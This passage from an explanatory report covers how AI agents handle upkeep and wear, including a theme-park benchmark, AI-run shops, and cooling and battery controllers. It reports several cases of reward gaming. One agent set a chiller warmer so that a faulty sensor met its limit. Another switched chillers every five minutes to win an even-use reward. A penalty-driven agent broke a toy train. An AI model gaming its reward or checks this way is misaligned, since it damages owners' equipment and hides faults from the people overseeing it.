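| Inference from the starting state | Delivered the battery and otherwise stayed at the door |

The relative-reachability agent failed because using the battery counts as a side effect. Maintenance also uses up resources, such as sealant and spare parts, which the simple roof example ignores. Once we include them, even a losses-only penalty can apply to upkeep.

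Krakovna and colleagues expected the inference method to cause interference, because it too relies on the starting state. But it did not interfere in a related test with a moving train that could break. The agent with the simple penalty immediately broke the train to keep it in place, while the inferring agent left the train alone because its exact position gave no evidence of what Alice wanted.

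But the method assumes that the agent knows how its world works, and that designers have already chosen the features that might matter, such as whether the train is running. It also needs a fair estimate of how long Alice had been there. When the researchers told it to assume she had been there for 100 steps, it performed worse with the batteries, because Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step to insert a battery. A building manager would have the same problem with a roof of unknown age.

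A neglected building poses a more serious problem. If the roof is already in condition 4 after six years, an agent using the same reasoning would take this as a sign that nobody cares about it and continue the neglect, though the owner may have lacked money or information. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell people when the inferred and specified rewards conflict and ask for more information. For a building with a large backlog, asking the owner would be safer than treating the backlog as evidence of what the owner wants.

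## Theme parks and shops run by language models

A language model can learn that machines need upkeep from a manual or from its training text, whereas the robot in the toy-train test had to infer from the state of a room that somebody wanted the train to keep running. In a simulated theme park, several leading models of 2025 had a manual and daily figures on every ride, and broken rides lowered their score. The best model still built more rides than its staff could maintain. Language models have also run a real shop and a real café since April 2026. Most of the known failures there concern orders, rotas and payments, so we can learn little from them about how well the agents look after the premises.

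### How the theme park works

Mini Amusement Parks, which Skyfall AI released in November 2025 and has since revised, puts a player in charge of a park on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic, changing a price or waiting. Guests then spend the day in the park. The easy game lasts 50 days and the medium game 100. Every type of ride, shop and employee comes in four versions, from the cheapest (yellow) through blue and green to the most expensive (red). All four are available from the start in the easy game, but in the medium game the player has to pay for research to unlock anything better than yellow.

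A ride can break down each time it operates, at a rate ranging from 0.1 percent for the yellow carousel to 4 percent for the red roller coaster. Guests can't use a broken ride until a mechanic repairs it, and the repair costs 4.5 percent of the ride's construction cost. Guests also leave dirt, which janitors clean from the rides and paths. Broken rides and dirt both lower the park's rating, and a lower rating reduces the number of guests who come.

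The manual gives these figures for mechanics:

| Mechanic | Daily wage | Repair rate | Repair rate per $100 of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | $15 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Blue | $100 | 8 | 8 |
| Green | $250 | 20 | 8 |
| Red | $1,000 | 50 | 5 |

Better mechanics cost more in wages for the same repair rate, but they take fewer days to hire. Four yellow mechanics match the repair rate of one blue mechanic for $60 a day instead of $100. But each hire uses up a day's action, so matching one red mechanic would take 25 days of hiring yellow ones. The better mechanics also move twice as fast, and red ones can work on a ride before it breaks. A day spent hiring can't be used to add a new ride, so the daily action is scarce in the same way as the worker's hours in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

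### A broken ride counts as much as a working one

The resale value of the rides counts towards the final score. According to the manual, the player can sell any ride for 66 percent of its building cost, with no deduction if it is broken or dirty. A blue roller coaster that cost $18,000 adds $11,880 to the score even if it has not run for a week, so resale value doesn't work as a handover charge here.

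Rides don't wear out. Each has a fixed breakdown rate, and the manual lists no increase for age or poor care. Neglect costs the park money almost at once but does no lasting damage, so in this respect the park is more like the Navy's steam traps than the Fern Hollow Bridge.

Maintenance should still be profitable until nearly the end of the game. A blue roller coaster carries 12 guests at up to $20 each and costs $25 to run, so a full run earns up to $215. A repair costs $810, which the ride earns back in four full runs at that price, excluding the mechanic's wages. An agent trying only to maximize its score might benefit from dismissing its mechanics on the last day or two, but not before.

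### More guests than the staff could handle

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran each model three times on each of three park layouts and expressed its score as a percentage of what expert human players achieved.

| Player | Easy game | Medium game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80% | 4.44% |
| GPT-5 with its own practice notes | 8.70% | 6.52% |
| Grok 4 | 2.82% | 0.44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28% | 1.06% |
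| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82% | 0.52% |
| Best reinforcement-learning agent | 7.83% | 2.08% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. For GPT-5 on the easy game, the standard deviation was 8.49 percentage points, almost as large as the average.

GPT-5 came first among the language models partly because it kept building. In the medium game it waited on fewer than 3 percent of days, while Claude and Gemini waited on more than 40 percent. In some games it built up to ten copies of the same ride, usually yellow or blue roller coasters, which need a lot of repairs. If ten blue roller coasters each ran 30 times a day, we would expect about six breakdowns a day.

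As the crowds grew, the yellow janitors and mechanics could no longer keep the paths clean or the rides working. Attendance then swung from day to day. A busy day left the park dirty, so few guests came the next day. That gave the janitors time to catch up, and the day after was busy again.

Building more rides doesn't fix this. Suppose the janitors can clean up after 120 guests a day, and that a clean park draws 160 guests and a dirty one 80. On Monday, 160 guests come and the janitors fall behind. On Tuesday only 80 come, the janitors catch up, and on Wednesday there are 160 again. Average attendance is 120, the number the janitors can handle. Now suppose the manager adds a ride, so that a clean park draws 200. The janitors need two quiet days to recover instead of one, and the average is still 120. If the park had enough janitors for 200 guests, 200 would come every day.

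GPT-5 kept building despite the drop in visitors. It could have hired more yellow-level staff or paid for research to unlock blue-level staff, and the designers intended the medium game to require that kind of foresight. But in all the games they reviewed, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found only one in which a model unlocked better janitors and mechanics, and in that game GPT-5 had its practice notes. Expert human players typically research every type of ride, shop and employee to at least the blue level.

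The models spent money on research, but often not usefully. They favoured the blue roller coaster, which was usually too expensive to build. Models other than GPT-5 unlocked it in 14 games, and in 13 of those they never built one. GPT-5 used what it unlocked, but in one game it took 16 days to build its first blue roller coaster.

### Models that had written down the answer

Before some of the games, the models had 100 days of practice in which they could give themselves unlimited money, unlock everything and undo a day. They wrote notes for later, which the researchers added to the instructions for the real games.

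In its notes, GPT-5 identified most of what its parks needed. On day 10 it recorded that a blue mechanic had restored the rides to nearly full operation. A day later it noted that keeping the rides working raised the park's rating and revenue. By day 43 it had concluded that "janitorial coverage must scale" as a park gets busier.

Gemini also noticed that a surge of guests made the park dirtier. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues said this would be useful if the model then hired janitors in advance, "which it won't do". Not all of Gemini's notes supported upkeep, though. In a large practice park, adding a twelfth red mechanic failed to restore full operation, and the park lost $12,749 that day.

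The notes may have helped GPT-5 a little. With them, its average on the medium game rose from 4.44 to 6.52 percent and it did more research. The only case of better staff also occurred in these games. But nine games with such varied results are too few to show that the notes caused the improvement. The manual already included a tip to hire mechanics promptly, so even the models without notes had read the basic advice.

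### Neglect by error, most likely

GPT-5's neglect of its park looks like a mistake, because it had little to gain from letting the park decay. Its daily report included how much of the day each ride had worked and how clean each path was. Neglect affected its score and cut its own ticket sales, often by the next day and well within the time horizon. No other budget paid for the repairs.

The prices make it doubtful that GPT-5 was right to put growth first. A blue mechanic costs $5,000 in wages over 50 days, less than the $6,120 that one blue roller coaster loses between purchase and resale. Research is also less expensive than it looks, because a day of slow research costs $2,000 but adds $1,500 to the final score. The expert players' habits also suggest that better staff were worth having. Still, with only one action a day, a dirty park with 20 rides might beat a clean one with 12. Aroca-Ouellette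 and colleagues did not replay GPT-5's games with more staff, so we can't rule this out for every game.

The manual may have caused some of the error. According to one passage, players can research staff, but the entry for the research command lists only rides and shops as permitted topics. A model that took this entry literally would not have tried to research better staff. That would be a failure of missing knowledge, which a corrected manual might be enough to fix. The conflict in the manual would not explain why GPT-5 failed to hire more yellow staff when attendance fell.

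Another experiment in the same study fits the idea that poor planning was to blame. The researchers let GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model, test five plans each day in an exact copy of the game, looking four days ahead. Its score more than tripled, from 0.29 to 0.96 percent on the easy game and from 0.44 to 1.60 percent on the medium one. The study did not measure how much of the gain came from better upkeep.

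The study reports the reinforcement-learning agents' scores but doesn't describe how well they maintained their rides. These agents learned from the score over as many as 100 million simulated days, so persistent neglect by them would be better evidence of a fault in the score than neglect by a language model playing its ninth game.

### How much weight the results can bear

The human players could practise as often as they liked, replay the same layouts and share strategies, and they usually needed five or six complete games to reach their best scores. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as an upper limit rather than a fair comparison.

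The models also saw only the last five days of play. This made it hard to carry out a long plan, and Grok 4 sometimes forgot what it was researching and started on something else. But five days should be enough to show that attendance is swinging from day to day, so the short memory is a better explanation for the lack of planning than for the failure to react to those swings.

Researchers described GPT-5's dirty parks after reading through the games. They did not report how many days each ride was broken or how many games showed the pattern, so we know that it happened and roughly why, but not how often.

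All the models date from 2025, and the study's 2026 revision added no newer ones. Current models are far more capable at long tasks and might manage the park's upkeep easily. If the neglect was an error, we should expect at least some improvement. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that on an older and simpler test, a simulated vending machine, language models already do better than the one human who tried it.

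### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, the company behind that vending-machine test, went on to open a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, and a café in Stockholm a few days later.

An agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a shop. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and it watches the shop through security cameras. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, handles almost everything except making and serving the coffee (Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026)).

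Both agents have neglected routine work. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and for months took no contractual action against an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It acted only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. In June, two visitors couldn't buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the human employee to take payment. Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that the shop had no window displays.

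Most of Mona's problems have been with ordering. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), drawing on the company's own account, reports that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, along with repeated mistakes in the bread order.

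Little of this is physical upkeep. A rota, a policy and a bread order all need regular attention, but they don't physically deteriorate. The Next Web's long list of failures includes no dirty or broken equipment. When the agents made mistakes in caring for the premises, they bought too much. Luna ordered supplies for the staff bathroom but misjudged the quantity, buying 1,000 toilet seat covers and then putting 999 of them on sale.

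### Why the premises reveal so little about upkeep

People do the physical work in both places. At Andon Market, attendants restock the shelves and look after customers (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). Andon Labs, not the agent, employs them (Fortune (2026)). A barista who sees scale building up in the coffee machine will probably clean it without waiting for Mona, so a café in good condition would reflect the baristas' work as much as Mona's management.

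Both businesses are also less than a year old, which is early for neglected equipment to fail. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's takings or more. So few sales put little wear on a coffee machine, but a café earning that little would struggle to pay for a new one.

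Stories like these can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is or whether a human manager would have done better, since plenty of new cafés lose money and order the wrong things. They are also a biased sample, because the baristas display Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they call the "Hall of Shame", and an order for 120 eggs is more likely to make the news than a ventilation filter that nobody has changed since spring.

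Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own name, describes the agent's day less selectively. It mentions contacting suppliers, pricing, ordering stock, scheduling staff, updating the website and posting on social media, mostly without human input. It doesn't mention care of the building. This is weak evidence, because the list is short and was never meant to be a full log, but it suggests what an agent attends to when told to make a profit.

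Forgetting may matter more for upkeep than any single mistake. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blames Mona's ordering on its limited context window, the amount of text that a language model can consider at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account (Newser). Much maintenance is due only every few months, and Luna lost track of its attendance policy in about that time. The policy was still in Luna's stored memory, so storing a maintenance plan may not be enough. Something also has to remind the agent of the plan on the right day. Ordinary maintenance software does this with dated work orders, and an agent could use the same software.

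Better models and tools seem to reduce this kind of error. In an earlier trial with Andon Labs, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its offices. The first version lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, revised the instructions, and gave the agent tools for tracking stock and customers. The Next Web reports that most of the loss-making weeks then disappeared. We can't say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the tools.

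### Does it help that language models know about filters?

Language models have learned from their training text that filters need changing, so some people may expect them to do such jobs without being told, and this view has some support. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained one reinforcement-learning agent with the same information and choices as the language models, and it scored only 0.50 percent on the easy game. They suggest that the better language models did well by comparison because they could draw on what they already knew. The agent that scored 7.83 percent played a simpler version of the game, in which fixed rules chose the prices and locations.

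But GPT-5 also had a manual that recommended mechanics and, in some games, its own notes on what mechanics achieve, and it still seldom acted on either. An agent can know that maintenance is needed and still put building new rides first. Pittsburgh's inspectors likewise knew that the drains at Fern Hollow needed clearing, and reported it for years.

A model's general knowledge also doesn't cover the details of a particular building. Mona's general knowledge presumably included the fact that cafés serve eggs, but it had not taken into account that this one had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Similarly, a model's training may cover the fact that filters clog, but not where this building's filters are, what size they are or when someone last changed them. Consistent with this, GPT-5's average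 on the easy game fell from 8.80 to 2.90 percent without the manual.

Side-effect penalties fail because no owner can list everything that decays, and this is where the models' knowledge could be most useful. A language model can write a good first list in a minute. The owner could ask for one when the agent takes over, have someone check it against the building, and enter the jobs in a calendar so that the agent no longer has to remember them at the right moment. This would prevent much of the neglect caused by error, though an agent under pressure to cut costs could still postpone each job as it came up.

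Neither the theme park nor the shops test whether a model will raise a maintenance job that nobody has mentioned, because the park's manual covers every maintenance job and people at the shops may step in before the model does. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes turning the operating histories of such businesses into repeatable tests, which could check for this behavior if the histories include the equipment.

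### Programs that an agent extends again and again

Software tests can show more quickly whether an agent maintains something it will need later. In some 2026 tests of coding agents, such as SlopCodeBench, an agent has to extend the same program repeatedly. At each stage, it can add the new feature in the quickest way, perhaps by copying a block of code and changing two lines, or it can tidy the program first. The shortcut works initially, but after several rounds the agent may have to make the same correction in five copies, and it may miss one.

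Leaving code messy is like skipping roof maintenance to save crew hours. If the test counts only whether the latest feature works, tidying the code improves the agent's score only when the mess would have interfered with a later feature. An agent that doesn't know more features are coming has even less reason to tidy up. To tell whether an agent neglected the code because of its incentives or by mistake, a researcher would have to know how many rounds were left and how much the mess would hinder the agent in them.

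Maintaining software differs from maintaining a building in several ways. A roof decays by itself, while an untouched program has trouble only when other software it relies on changes. An agent can read every line of a program but can't see inside a wall. It can also run hundreds of checks on a program in a few minutes and restore yesterday's version if something breaks, but it can't restore a building that way. Agents that maintain their code well might therefore still neglect a roof, but if they let code deteriorate despite these advantages, that would be a reason to worry about putting them in charge of a building.

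The agent creates most of the mess in such a program, so the test is a better match for machines that wear out because of how a controller runs them than for roofs that decay in the rain.

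## Cooling plants and batteries whose controllers cause wear

A controller can wear out a machine without skipping any repairs. Frequent starts damage a chiller, and every charge and discharge uses up some of a battery's life. A side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline would count this wear, because the agent causes it, but not the decay of a roof. A machine has to run to be useful, though, so the owner also needs to decide how much wear to accept. Engineers have mostly protected cooling plants by limiting what the agent may do, while battery researchers more often deduct the cost of wear from the agent's score.

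### Two buildings and 83 limits

DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, to test a controller for chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including each chiller's water temperature and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers in use. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. It saved 9 percent of energy at a university campus and 13 percent at a mixed-use building, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

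The comparison was fairly careful. For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between the agent and Trane's ordinary control program, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They had also tuned Trane's program beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent whose reward did not count wear. The engineers instead protected the equipment with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings, which also covered comfort and safety. One limit stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Before shutting down a chiller, the agent would therefore have had to predict whether the others could cope for two hours, but its model looked only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers wrote separate rules for the decisions that mattered most for wear on the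 chillers, including how many should run. They also kept the agent from choosing the order in which chillers start and stop, because the plant has to balance their running time over several weeks.

Getting the limits right took a long time. Some contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted setting, in which case Trane's program took over. Others ruled out settings that Trane's program was already using, and the engineers relaxed those limits.

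The published results cover energy use and how well the agent kept within its limits, but not wear, and three months would have been too short to see much of it. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers used less power. That may have reduced wear on the chillers while increasing it on the towers' fans, but the reward measured only their electricity use.

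The agent also learned to work around faulty sensors. In some cases, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent set the chiller to 47°F, so the main sensor read 45°F. This saved energy, but it could hide a fault that a technician should fix. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the building was getting warmer water than the limit allowed.

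### How a reward for even use caused rapid switching

Operators try to use their chillers equally so that no single machine wears out early. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for doing this in a simulated plant with two chillers, one of which had to be running at any time. One agent learned to switch chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines.

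The reward formula favored frequent switching. At each five-minute step, the agent earned 30 × h⁵ points for even use, where h is 0 if only one chiller has ever run and 1 if both have run for equally long. An agent that runs the first chiller for four hours and then changes to the second earns none of these points during those four hours, and an hour after the change it still earns only about 6 a step. An agent that swaps the chillers every five minutes earns close to 30 a step within the first hour. Starting a chiller takes extra electricity, but the reward for saving power was at most 4 points a step, too little to discourage the switching.

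The researchers tried penalizing frequent switching, but agents then struggled to learn anything useful. Dividing the job between two agents worked better. The first chose which chillers to run, then handed control for between five minutes and four hours to the second, which adjusted the water temperature. This pair ran each chiller for hours at a time and used 10 percent less energy than the agent that switched rapidly.

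However, the pair earned slightly less reward than the rapid switcher. The first agent was free to swap the chillers every few minutes but didn't learn to. A more capable agent might learn that rapid switching earns more reward, but a firm two-hour limit would prevent it from switching that often.

### Newer controllers in data centres

The best-documented recent deployment is in a large commercial data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was trained on the site's past operating records and then set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the server rooms. In 2,000 hours of experiments, the agent cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 percent without breaking any safety or operating limit.

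Its reward has this form, where the β terms are weights:

constant − β₁ × (fan speeds cubed) − β₂ × (heat near the servers) − β₃ × (valve openings) − β₄ × (heat of the air supplied)

The formula cubes fan speed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 80 percent speed uses only about half its full power. Slower fans probably last longer too, so saving energy may reduce wear here. But the formula has no penalty for changing a fan's speed or moving a valve, so an agent that readjusted every valve every few minutes would lose no reward for the wear on the valve motors.

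Phaidra, which sells AI agents that control cooling plants, likewise presents energy savings and lower wear as going together. It reports that its agent cut excess equipment run time by 50.9 percent at the drugmaker Merck. That is the company's own figure, and equipment that runs for less time could still start more often.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each action in a simulated copy of the cooling plant before taking it. If the action would break a safety limit, the system replaces it with the nearest permitted one. An engineer can also review the action. The system saved up to 4.09 percent in a real data centre. A check like this could catch rapid switching, but only if the safety limits covered it.

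The smaller saving doesn't show that the extra check reduces savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. We know even less about wear. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours are less than three months, while fans and valves usually take years to wear out.

### A battery trade that earns 3 cents and loses 1

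Grid batteries make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Suppose a battery costs $200 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity and lasts 5,000 full cycles. Each kWh that it stores and sells then uses up $200/5,000, or 4 cents, of battery. If an agent buys power at 5 cents and sells it at 8, it appears to earn 3 cents, but the owner loses 1 cent. (This ignores the energy lost in charging.)

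With a 1,000 kWh battery, one such trade a day earns $30 and causes $40 of battery wear. After 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, the agent has earned $150,000 and the owner needs a new battery, which costs $200,000. An owner who looks only at trading income sees a profit every year until then.

The owner can avoid this by charging the agent for wear as it occurs. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) does so with this formula:

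wear charge = (health lost in this step / health lost over the whole life) × replacement cost

Health is the share of its original performance that the battery retains. If owners replace the $200,000 battery when its health falls to 80 percent, a drop from 95.00 to 94.99 percent costs the agent 0.01/20 × $200,000, or $100. This is a handover charge paid in instalments. Because the agent pays in the same step as it trades, the cost still counts under a short horizon or heavy discounting.

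The cost of a drop in battery health depends on when the owner plans to replace the battery. If the owner planned to replace it at 60 percent health instead of 80, the same drop would cost $50.

Even a correct replacement cost can be the wrong price for wear. The right price is the future income that the owner loses as the battery ages, and this depends on electricity prices and ageing rates that nobody knows yet, as *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) points out. Suppose the owner's lease ends in ten years and the battery will then be worthless. At one cycle a day, it will have used only 3,650 of its 5,000 cycles by then. The remaining 1,350 cycles are worth nothing unless the agent uses them before the lease ends, so some 3-cent trades would be worth making after all.

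### Why deep cycles cost more

The 4-cent figure is based on a battery that always charges and discharges completely. Shallower cycles cause much less wear for the same amount of energy. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small lithium-ion cell that lasts 500 cycles if it discharges completely each time, but more than 50,000 if it discharges by only a tenth. The shallow cycles deliver at least ten times as much energy over the cell's life. Cycling makes cracks grow in the battery's active material, much as repeated bending does in metal, and deep cycles do disproportionate damage.

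For the battery in their simulations, Xu and colleagues put the share of life lost in a cycle of depth d at 0.000524 × d^2.03. The exponent is close to 2, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the damage while only doubling the energy sold. At their battery price of $300 per kWh, the formula gives these costs:

| Depth of each cycle | Cycles until worn out by cycling alone | Wear per kWh sold |
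|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 204,000 | 1.5 cents |
| 50% | About 7,800 | 7.7 cents |
| 80% | 3,000 | 12.5 cents |
| 100% | About 1,900 | 15.7 cents |

An agent that accounts for wear will often use only part of the battery. It should keep discharging until the wear from the next kWh costs as much as trading that kWh earns. That happens at a depth of discharge of about 10 percent with a 3-cent margin and about 32 percent with a 10-cent margin.

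### The same battery with and without a wear cost

Xu and colleagues simulated a 12.5 MWh battery trading electricity at 2015 prices in southeastern Massachusetts. Their program calculated the best plan for each day with perfect knowledge of that day's prices; it was not a learning agent. They ran it with no wear cost, with a flat wear cost per kWh, and with a wear cost that rose in 16 steps as the battery discharged more deeply. The table shows the results for a market where prices changed every five minutes. The last row multiplies yearly revenue by battery life and subtracts the battery's $3.75 million price.

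| | No wear cost | Flat wear cost | 16-step wear cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $789,000 | $304,000 | $372,000 |
| Wear from cycling, per year | $2.89 million | $81,000 | $96,000 |
| Profit per year after that wear | −$2.10 million | $223,000 | $276,000 |
| Battery life | 1.1 years | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |
| Lifetime revenue minus battery price | −$2.8 million | −$1.3 million | −$0.8 million |

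The controller with no wear cost earned more than twice as much revenue as either of the others and wore out the battery in little over a year. Better forecasting would not have helped, because the controller already knew every price in advance. This is the same problem as neglect by incentive, except that the agent does the damage by trading rather than by skipping upkeep.

The flat cost was too high for shallow cycles. It came to about 17 cents per kWh at any depth, while the 16 steps ranged from about 1 cent to 33 cents. The flat-cost controller therefore passed up profitable trades on small price differences. In the day-ahead market, where prices are steadier, it never traded, while the 16-step controller earned $10,000 a year after the cost of wear.

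The last row is negative throughout because the battery also loses a tenth of its life each year from aging, which costs $375,000 whether or not it trades. At those prices, the battery was not worth buying for this purpose, but an owner who already had one would have lost the least with the 16-step cost.

More recent studies also find that leaving out wear makes trading look better than it is. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) trained an agent to manage a building's batteries and its users' electric cars. Ignoring wear made the operating cost appear 34 percent lower in summer and 32 percent lower in winter, savings the study calls unrealistic. Because the cars belong to their drivers, an agent scored only on the building's costs could save money by wearing out the drivers' batteries.

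Even a rough estimate of wear can help. *Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage* (2025) simulated 180 days at a station that trades electricity with the batteries it keeps for swapping. Compared with simple rules, a controller with a crude wear model made about the same profit and reduced the average cost of wear by about 17 percent, though it wore some batteries much more than others. More detailed models did better on both profit and wear. Making wear more even did not reduce it, as with Wong and colleagues' chillers. The method that aimed for the most even wear ignored electricity prices, kept buying power without selling it, and aged the batteries faster by charging them aggressively.

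All these battery lifetimes are estimates from ageing formulas, since none of the researchers ran a real battery until it wore out. Xu and colleagues used the same ageing curve to set the wear cost and judge the results. If the curve is wrong, the controller will make bad trades, and no one could detect this from the evaluation.

### A limit or a price?

An owner who sets a hard limit needs to know roughly what a machine can stand and how to count the relevant events, but doesn't need to put a dollar value on the wear. To set a price on wear instead, the owner has to know how much of the machine's life each action uses up and what that life is worth.

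Battery wear can be priced because manufacturers can test how many cycles a cell lasts, and the cost of a new one is known. To price chiller wear, we would need to know how much each start shortens the life of a machine that may run for decades. DeepMind's engineers considered using penalties instead of limits on sensor readings, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values".

The main drawback of a limit is that it doesn't account for the cost of the actions it permits. A limit of one switch every two hours allows up to 12 a day. If each switch saves $5 of energy and does $20 of damage to the chiller, an agent scored only on energy would make all 12, at a net cost to the owner of $180 a day.

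A limit also can't adapt to how much an action is worth. Xu and colleagues object to daily caps on battery cycles for this reason. Suppose the $200 battery has one chance to trade on Monday, at a 3-cent margin, and three on Tuesday, at 20 cents each. An agent that ignores wear but is limited to one cycle a day will trade once on each day. After 4 cents of wear per trade, the owner gains 15 cents per kWh of capacity over the two days. An agent that is charged 4 cents per trade for wear will skip Monday and trade three times on Tuesday, and the owner will gain 48 cents.

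The comparison changes if the wear estimate is wrong. Suppose the cells last only 2,500 cycles, perhaps because the site is hot, so the true cost of wear is 8 cents. An agent that still counts wear as 4 cents will accept every trade with a 5-cent margin, and the owner will lose 3 cents each time. Three such trades a day will wear out the battery in 2.3 years. With a cap of one cycle a day, the trades would still lose money, but the battery would last almost seven years.

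If the cells instead last 10,000 cycles, the true cost is only 2 cents. The agent paying 4 cents will turn down 3-cent trades that would have earned the owner 1 cent. The owner loses income, but the battery isn't harmed. The loss can be hard to notice because an idle battery looks well cared for.

Neither method protects against kinds of wear that its designers left out. Xu and colleagues penalized only cycle depth, assuming that the cells stayed at 25°C and that fast charging had little effect. Long periods at a high charge and extreme temperatures also age a battery. An agent penalized only for cycle depth has no reason to avoid keeping a battery full through a hot afternoon to sell the energy at the evening peak.

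Owners can combine charge limits with a price on wear, and researchers often do. Xu and colleagues priced the battery's wear and also kept its charge between 15 and 95 percent. *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control* (2024) used a range of 10 to 90 percent and a wear price of 1 cent per kWh. In that study, enforcing the battery's limits through a penalty made the agent avoid full charges and discharges more than necessary, so it used the battery less.

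For the $200 battery, an owner could charge the agent 4 cents per kWh and cap it at two cycles a day. The agent could still make most of its best trades. If the cells turned out to last only 2,500 cycles, the battery would survive for at least 3.4 years, which should be long enough for a yearly capacity test to reveal the mistake.

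## AI systems whose task is maintenance

Unlike the controllers of cooling plants and batteries, which cause wear while doing another job, some AI systems exist only to maintain equipment. They either choose which parts to inspect and repair or forecast which parts will fail. These systems provide the best evidence that AI can reduce neglect. In simulations, trained planners usually keep equipment working at a lower total cost than engineers' standard rules do, and armed forces and transport companies credit failure forecasts with preventing accidents and breakdowns. These systems have an advantage over the office-block agent because their designers include the cost of failure from the outset.

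### Planning repairs when the damage is hidden

A planner seldom knows a part's true condition. It works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible condition, and can pay for an inspection to improve that belief. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

In the simulated system that Bhustali and colleagues built, each of four parts is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. In a step without repairs, the first part has an 18 percent chance of becoming badly damaged if it was undamaged, and a 13 percent chance of failing if it was badly damaged. The planner starts out 60 percent sure that the part is undamaged and 40 percent sure that it is badly damaged. After one step, the probabilities are:

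- undamaged: 0.6 × 0.82 = 49.2%
- badly damaged: 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.87 = 45.6%
- failed: 0.4 × 0.13 = 5.2%

An inspection carries a 5-point penalty and can be wrong. For example, it reports bad damage for 80 percent of badly damaged parts, but also for 20 percent of undamaged ones. To update its belief, the planner multiplies the probability of each condition by the chance that a part in that condition would produce the report, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

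| Condition | Before the inspection | After a report of no damage | After a report of bad damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 49.2% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Badly damaged | 45.6% | 10.4% | 78.3% |
| Failed | 5.2% | 0% | 0.6% |

The planner loses 50 points for repairing this part. At every step, it also loses 750 points times the probability that the whole system has failed, which depends on how many parts the system needs. If each part has a 5.2 percent chance of having failed, the planner loses 144 points a step when the system needs all four parts, but less than a hundredth of a point when one working part is enough. A worn part can therefore need urgent repair in one system and none in another.

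### Learned planners against engineers' rules

If each part has three possible actions, a planner in charge of four parts chooses among 81 combinations, and a planner in charge of 100 parts chooses among more than 10⁴⁷. Researchers therefore often train a separate agent for each part and give all the agents the same reward.

*IMP-MARL* (Leroy, Morato and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in simulated systems with up to 100 agents, including offshore wind farms. It compared the agents with a rule that inspects the riskiest parts at fixed intervals and repairs any crack it finds. The paper tuned the rule by trying every combination of interval and number of inspected parts and keeping the best one. Most of the learning methods beat the rule in most of the systems, but their advantage shrank in the larger wind farms, and some training runs did worse than the rule.

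Nobody could compute the best plan for such large systems, so the study couldn't show how far the agents fell short of it. Bhustali and colleagues limited their system to four parts so that a conventional solver could find a nearly optimal plan. The table shows the total discounted cost of each approach. For the separate-agent approach, it uses the best method's best training run.

| Parts the system needs | Nearly optimal plan | Separate agents | Best standard rule | Agents' saving over the rule |
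|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 24% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 144.3 | 159.3 | 9% |
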